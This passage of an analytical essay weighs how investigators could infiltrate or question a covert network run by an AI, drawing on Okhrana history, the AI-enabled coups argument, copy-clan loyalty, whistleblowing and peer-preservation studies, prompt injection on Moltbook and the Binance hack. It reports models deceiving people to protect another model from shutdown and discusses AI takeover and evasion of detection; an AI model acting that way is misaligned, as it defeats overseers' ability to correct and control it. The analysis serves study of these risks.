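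The fourth condition was that the centre held the most knowledge. In an AI-directed network the AI could be the centre, so a police agent could not rise to that position as Malinovsky did. To get everything the AI knew, investigators would have to turn it or copy it.

The fifth condition was that leaders distrusted accusations. An AI might not share Lenin's pride in a man he had promoted, but nobody has tested how an AI would treat an accusation against its most useful helper. It might also hear fewer accusations, because helpers who never met could not notice if one of them was living suspiciously well, as Brendinsky was.

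### Records and confessions

An AI's helpers also leave evidence before anyone questions them. Luna recruited through the job site Indeed and manages the shop by email, telephone, security camera and payment card, so several companies hold parts of the record. The court was able to read Chail's conversations with the chatbot. Krook cites the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for ordering a company to keep conversations with an AI. That was a civil case, so it does not settle what a criminal investigator could demand, but it shows that users cannot count on being able to delete their conversations.

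The RentAHuman account with 20 adverts used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times, but its account number linked all the adverts. The researchers also found 55 groups of adverts with nearly identical titles. An investigator might use such similarities to connect helpers even if the AI used a different account for each.

Seven simple text rules flagged 52 adverts, and the researchers judged 51 of them to be abusive. The rules would probably do worse elsewhere, because the researchers wrote them after studying these same adverts. They would also miss a crime divided into harmless-looking errands, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that such filters examine combinations of tasks.

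Some people would talk without being asked. When reporters from Pirate Wires visited Luna's shop, an employee confirmed the dismissal to them. He had nothing to hide, so his case is weak evidence about criminals. But Bakai had much more to lose when he went to Burtsev. A helper might go to the police because of his conscience, a quarrel over money, or the sudden discovery that his employer was an AI.

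### What one informer could reveal

The greatest difference from the Bolsheviks is that an AI could deal with each helper separately. A human organiser has time for only a few people, but an AI could write to hundreds at once without introducing them to one another. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a fraud in which one worker would create accounts in a false name and another would use them, neither knowing that the other existed.

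In the earlier example of a party with ten cells, an ordinary member could name four others. A helper who works only with the AI may be unable to name anyone, but the police can still trace the payments. Suppose that an AI has 20 helpers, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting to the police, and that the police can trace everyone paid from the same account as the informer.

| Helpers paid from each account | Chance that at least one helper reports | Share of helpers the police can expect to identify |
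|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 5% |
| 5 | 64% | 23% |
| 20 | 64% | 64% |

Keeping helpers apart reduces what the police learn from one who talks, but only if the payments and messages are separate too. It does not make anyone less likely to talk. Every extra account needs a name that a bank or platform will accept, and each name may lead to another person.

Keeping the helpers separate also makes them depend on the AI. In June 2026 two members of a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs at Luna's shop, where customers order from the AI by telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty was not authorised to take their money, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails. Helpers who know only their own task might have to stop as soon as investigators cut their connection to the AI, whereas a Bolshevik cell could carry on for a while after losing contact with its committee.

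### False identities at a distance

People can easily pretend to be someone else when they deal with others remotely. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes how a single advert for a remote job attracted AI-written applications and an impersonator. Both an AI posing as an ordinary employer and police posing as its helpers could use false names. The Okhrana needed a real person for every police agent it placed, whereas a police force with AI could offer a suspicious recruiter a hundred plausible applicants.

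American police have already bought a product of roughly this kind. The Marshall Project (2025) lists Overwatch, made by Massive Blue, among new police uses of AI reported in the press that April. According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, Overwatch scans social media for possible suspects and then talks to them through invented people, including a 14-year-old boy, pimps and escorts. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* describes one of these personas, "Jason", as a shy bilingual teenager who likes anime and hiking.

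Criminal Legal News reports no arrests from Overwatch after six months. It might have collected useful information anyway, but Massive Blue and its police customers have disclosed too little about how it works for outsiders to tell. Nobody has shown that any of its characters has joined a secret group, won its trust or turned a member. An invented person cannot attend a meeting or carry a parcel, so a recruiter who asks for physical work can expose him, unless the police send a real officer in his place.

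These systems could revive the problem of the agent provocateur. If Chail's chatbot had been a police character, its praise for his plan would have been incitement by the state. The police would need to keep every message so that a court could see who first proposed the crime. They would also need limits on whom they approached. Massive Blue offered Overwatch for use on "college protestors" as well as traffickers, which recalls the British undercover officers who spent years reporting on people who posed no threat.

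### Replacing the people who might inform

An AI that replaced its human helpers would not have to worry about their loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They are mainly concerned with a small group of people who use AI to seize power. Their argument has four main premises:

1. In the past, nobody could seize or hold power without many other people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help or reveal the plot.
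2. AI systems will become capable enough to replace many of these people.
3. The systems could be loyal to a few leaders, either openly or through secret loyalties that someone had built into them.
4. A few people could gain control of the most capable systems before anyone else had comparable ones.

If all four premises hold, a would-be dictator loses an important check on his power. The Okhrana's reliance on police agents supports the first premise. The argument also applies to an AI with its own aims, if that AI takes the place of the human leaders and other AI systems cooperate with it.

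One objection is that replacing an army or a civil service takes years and is hard to hide. The people losing their jobs, and the engineers installing the new systems, could raise the alarm while they still had some power. But each step might look like ordinary cost-cutting, and a few people might be enough to install a secret loyalty. The objection is stronger against an open takeover of a whole state than against a small network that never employed many people.

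The third premise is also uncertain, because AI systems might refuse to help or report the plot themselves. The Forethought report recommends building AI systems that obey the law and will not assist a coup. A human plotter who dismisses the people who could have stopped him also loses those who could have checked whether the AI was obeying him, so he might clear the way for an AI that sought power for itself. Losing those checks gives a plotter a reason to hesitate, but it also increases the danger from an AI with its own aims.

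An AI that worked without people would still leave some evidence. It would run on computers that somebody owns, and there would be records of its payments and messages. The police would lose their informers but could still investigate these.

### The people an AI would still need

The second premise is not yet true of physical work. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says its businesses have no human decision-makers, but they still employ people for jobs the AI cannot do. When its café needed a barista, the AI advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Robots may eventually take over such jobs, but for now a network that needs someone at a particular place has to trust that person.

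Fewer helpers would mean fewer possible informers. If each has a 5% chance of reporting, cutting their number from 20 to five lowers the chance that anyone reports from 64% to 23%. But the five who remain may be the most exposed, because they do the work that requires a body or a legal identity. If each of them has a 15% chance of reporting, the chance that anyone reports is 56%, so most of the benefit is lost.

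Those five would differ in what they knew. A courier who delivers one parcel can describe the parcel and the messages about it. Someone who signs a lease, opens a bank account or looks after the computers may know how the network pays for everything and where its equipment is. In Luna's case, Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. A hidden network would need someone to do this under his own name or a false one, and he would probably realise something was wrong. Investigators would learn more by turning him than by arresting couriers, whom the AI could replace for about $25 each.

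## Whether AI agents could be turned, impersonated or questioned

An AI that replaced its human helpers would probably use copies of itself. The Okhrana turned party members by offering money, threatening prison or exploiting a grievance. A copy earns no wages and cannot be imprisoned, so investigators would have much less to offer it or threaten it with. But they could attack a copy in ways that would never work on a person, and a method that worked on one copy might work on all of them.

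### The case for loyal copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gave an early version of the argument that copies would be loyal. He was writing about emulations, programs that would imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A saved emulation has particular motives and loyalties, and every copy starts with the same ones.
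2. Whoever runs the copies can test them exhaustively in staged situations and inspect their software, and so learn how loyal they are.
3. Experience might change a copy's values, but deleting each copy after a short time and starting again from the saved version prevents this.
4. Copies that care more about the group's aims than about their own survival will agree to the deletion.

Shulman calls such a group a superorganism. He imagines a war in which retaliation would destroy 90% of the side that attacked first. Attackers who cared about their own lives would each face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, the loss would be temporary, since the survivors could copy themselves onto new hardware.

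In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about digital minds in general. Large human groups work inefficiently because their members never want quite the same thing. Bostrom argued that a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem.

If Shulman and Bostrom are right, the first three of the five conditions behind the Okhrana's success would mostly disappear. The network would copy its members instead of recruiting them from among people the police could reach, and they would not fear arrest. The network would judge their loyalty by testing the saved version they were copied from, whereas the Bolsheviks had to rely on a member's record of service.

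### Why copies might not share an aim

Shulman's third step suits short tasks. A copy that had to keep up a false identity for months would need a long memory, and no two copies would remember the same things. A fresh copy could read the last one's notes, but anyone who altered them could change what it believed.

Today's AI agents differ from one another from the start. Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by the security company 10a Labs, explains that people write the files that set out what each agent on the site believes, how it talks and when it posts. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore serve owners with opposite aims, and copies of one model could work for both a secret network and the police unit hunting it.

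Bostrom's definition of a copy clan also assumes that the copies share a goal. Two exact copies of a selfish program would each seek money or computing power for itself, which could bring them into conflict. Shulman accepts that self-concerned emulations would rather escape than be deleted, but he expects competition in an unregulated market to favour self-sacrificing ones because they would be more productive. His prediction is about emulations, and nobody has selected today's models in this way.

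In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that larger groups are much less successful at achieving shared values and loyalty. Copying AI agents might be an exception because it does not depend on persuading anyone, but it guarantees only that the copies start out alike.

The copies might also share an aim that conflicts with the network's, such as reporting crimes. Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, gave AI agents tasks in which they came across staged misconduct. Some models contacted outside authorities without being asked, and the rate varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate, while giving it a more complicated task lowered it. In 2025, Anthropic tried out Petri, an automated testing tool, on 14 models, and some tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in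 sweets. Investigators who relied on such reports would have to sort through many false ones.

By contrast, in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues found that some models deceived people to protect another model from being shut down. All these experiments used invented situations, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would report or shield real criminals. An AI with aims of its own would presumably not choose copies that might inform on it. But it might still use ordinary commercial models for some of its work, and these could report it as a human helper could.

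Investigators might even be able to bargain with an AI. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes offering an AI with hidden aims something it wants in return for revealing them. An AI that expected to be caught anyway might accept, but only if it believed the promise. A captured copy has little reason to believe it, because its captors can restart and deceive it as often as they like.

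### Fifty people and fifty copies

Suppose a network has 50 members and investigators have a 2% chance of turning each of them. If the members are people who decide independently, the exposure formula gives 1 − 0.98^50, or a 64% chance that at least one turns. If they are copies of one AI agent, with a 2% chance of sharing a flaw that investigators can exploit, the chance that any of them turns is only 2%, but then all 50 do. The expected number of turned members is one in both cases.

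The network could also use five different models, with ten copies of each:

| | 50 people | Five models, ten copies of each | 50 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one member turns | 64% | 10% | 2% |
| Average number turned, if any are | 1.6 | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that all 50 turn | Almost nil | Almost nil | 2% |
| Expected number turned | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using several models protects the network from losing everything at once, but it also removes much of the argument that the agents would be loyal, because different models do not start with the same motives.

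Which column is worst for the network depends on how much each member knows. A single informer, Malinovsky, did the Bolsheviks enormous harm because he was one of their leaders and knew a great deal. A network whose members each knew very little could survive losing one or two of them, and would have more to fear from the 2% chance of losing them all.

The 2% would probably not stay fixed either. A failed approach to a party member could warn the whole party, but investigators with their own copy of the model could try one method after another in private. If each of 100 methods had an independent 2% chance of working, there would be an 87% chance that at least one worked. The true figure would be lower, because a model that resists one method will often resist similar ones. Still, fifty copies of a model that anyone can download are much less safe than the table suggests. An AI that nobody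 else could obtain, or that had altered itself, would be better protected.

### Hostile instructions

An AI agent built on a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text. A web page, email or document can therefore contain a sentence that the agent follows as if its operator had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

AI agents on Moltbook regularly encountered malicious posts. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days, and a security expert then checked the posts it marked as malicious. 10a Labs counted 3,378 malicious posts, or 1.48% of the total. Some were attempts to obtain passwords, and others told AI agents to run commands on their owners' computers or install untrusted software. An AI agent that read 100 posts at random would have had a 77% chance of seeing at least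 one malicious post.

The study's larger figure, that 18.28% of posts were harmful, is less useful here because most of those posts were manipulative rhetoric, a category that *When Agents Talk* says it may have overcounted. The malicious posts show that a stranger could put instructions in front of thousands of AI agents with almost no effort, but not how many of the agents obeyed. By contrast, the Okhrana's case officers had to work on one prisoner at a time.

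Hostile instructions can also spread. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million AI agents chatting in random pairs, and put a doctored image into the memory of one of them. The image made that AI agent misbehave and pass the image to its partners, which then did the same. If the number affected doubled every round, it would reach a million in 20 rounds. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that written instructions could also copy themselves from one AI agent to the next.

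Both experiments used older models, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist such attacks. How the attack spreads still matters for any network that relies on compartmentation. A Bolshevik prisoner could protect others by staying silent, but silence would not stop a self-copying instruction, because it travels along the same links as the network's own orders. If it reached a central AI that wrote to every copy, it could reach them all in one more step.

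Police would have reasons to use this method sparingly. The instruction could spread to AI agents that had nothing to do with the network. It would also spoil evidence, because a court could not easily tell what an AI agent had done by itself from what the police's text had made it do, a problem the Okhrana also had with its agents provocateurs.

### Posing as a member

Investigators could impersonate an AI agent instead of turning one. This was easy on Moltbook. Each AI agent proved its identity with a token, a long password that its software sent with every message. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers found 1.5 million tokens in the site's database, which was open to anyone. A person with an AI agent's valid token could act as that agent and, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out, inject malicious instructions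 in its name.

Wiz found that people could post as AI agents without stealing a token, by sending the site an ordinary web request. It also found that the 1.5 million registered AI agents belonged to about 17,000 people. The site closed the holes in its database a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it, but a person could still get past its test for keeping humans out.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out how many of the accounts were really running by themselves. The software behind most of them woke up at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and post. A person who told an AI agent to post at once would break the rhythm. Li measured how much the gaps between posts varied for the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times:

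| Timing of posts | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Probably autonomous | 15.3% |
| In between | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Irregular | Probably under human influence | 54.8% |

Six episodes on the site drew worldwide attention, including one in which AI agents seemed to found a religion. Li traced four of the six to accounts with irregular timing and none to a clearly autonomous account.

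The method has weaknesses. An AI agent might post irregularly because of a technical fault. Li's check of the posts' wording did not help, since promotional language was about as common with regular timing as with irregular. A police officer who knew about the method could also post on a timer. But the result shows that thousands of apparent AI agents could have people behind them without other users being able to tell.

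Moltbook was an open website, and its founder had an AI write all the code. A secret network would take more care, and could give every copy a secret key for signing its messages. Investigators would then need a computer that the network already trusted.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's report on the October 2026 theft from its cryptocurrency exchange. In June, an engineer on the team that looked after the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered program from a search advert. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the hackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did.

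In September the hackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that they interviewed him several times, once by video call with the supposed chief executive. They then gave him a test assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of the first engineer and another member of the wallet team. Nine days later they stole about $6.3 billion, of which Binance got about $2.85 billion frozen. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group and that North Korea denied the accusation.

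Binance has not explained how the hackers got the AI tool to help them. They may have fed it hostile instructions or just used it as the engineer would have. The company later rebuilt the tool's access controls, which suggests that the old controls trusted the engineer's computer too readily. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says that the only new element in the attack was the use of the victim's own AI, and that every other step could have been done without AI.

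Segal also notes that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting that he was looking for another job, though Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance. An AI tool has no such reason, but it cannot report an intruder it mistakes for its user. Binance's tool did not belong to a secret network, so the theft is evidence only about the method of attack. It suggests that investigators who controlled one account in such a network could use whatever trust the network's AI agents placed in that account.

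### Running the service the members use

Investigators do not have to approach any member if they control a service that all the members need. The best precedent is ANOM, a brand of encrypted phone that the FBI secretly ran for criminals.

In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a company that sold such phones to drug traffickers. A man who had distributed its phones was developing a successor, ANOM. He was facing charges and offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. He then supplied the phones to distributors who already trusted him, and the system sent the police a hidden copy of every message. By June 2021, when the police revealed the operation, criminals had used about 12,000 phones in more than 100 countries and sent some 27 million messages. The police made more than 800 arrests.

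The operation began the way the Okhrana's usually did, with a man in legal trouble making a bargain. But a police agent in the Bolshevik party could report only what he saw and heard, while this man's cooperation exposed thousands of people he had never met, regardless of their loyalty to one another.

AI agents depend on services at least as much as drug traffickers do. A network that does not own its computers has to rent them, and it may have to rent the model as well. The company that supplies the model can then examine what each copy reads and writes, which is how Anthropic could describe what the Chinese hackers had done with Claude. Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between Moltbook's AI agents stored without encryption, some of which contained passwords for other companies' services.

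ANOM worked partly because the police had closed rival services, and customers with few alternatives moved to it. An AI that ran a downloaded model on its own hardware would give investigators fewer ways to infiltrate it. It could also inspect the software it used more carefully than the traffickers did. In March 2021 an anonymous blogger who had examined an ANOM phone warned that it was sending data to suspicious places, yet the operation continued for another three months.

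### Questioning a seized copy

Shulman describes exhaustive testing as a way to ensure that copies are loyal. Investigators who seized a saved copy could use the same technique to question it. They could ask a question, record the answer, restore the copy to its earlier state and try a different approach. A prisoner of the Okhrana could learn from the questions how much the police knew and prepare for the next session, but a restored copy would not remember the earlier sessions.

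Repeated attempts would therefore be much more likely to succeed than a single one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting a guilty copy to admit that it belongs to the network, the chance of at least one admission after 300 attempts would be 95%.

But an innocent copy might also say what its questioners seemed to want. If it makes a false admission in 0.5% of attempts, there is a 78% chance that it will make at least one in 300. An admission would then raise investigators' suspicion from 10% to only about 12%. They would do better to ask for something they could check, such as an account number or the location of a computer. A correct answer that the copy could not have guessed would be strong evidence, even if it took 300 attempts to get.

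A seized copy could reveal only what it had access to. The model contains general knowledge and habits, but the network's names and plans would mostly be in notes and messages, and a copy that did one small job might have received very few of them. Investigators could still use the copy to predict what the others would do. For example, they could make it appear to the copy that it had lost contact with the rest of the network, and see where it turned for help. The other copies might well do the same in that situation. The Okhrana could not have learned this from a prisoner, because his comrades would each have reacted in their own way.

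It would be much harder to establish what an AI was ultimately trying to achieve. Anthropic has complete access to its own models and can test them as often as it likes. It claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims was low. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed this claim. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

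Questioning a seized copy is difficult because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Restoring the copy would erase its memory of earlier questions, but it might still work out from the current one that it was under investigation. Police who had seized a single copy would usually know far less about it than Anthropic knows about its own models. They would be more likely to find out where the network kept its money than whether a copy that offered to help them was sincere.
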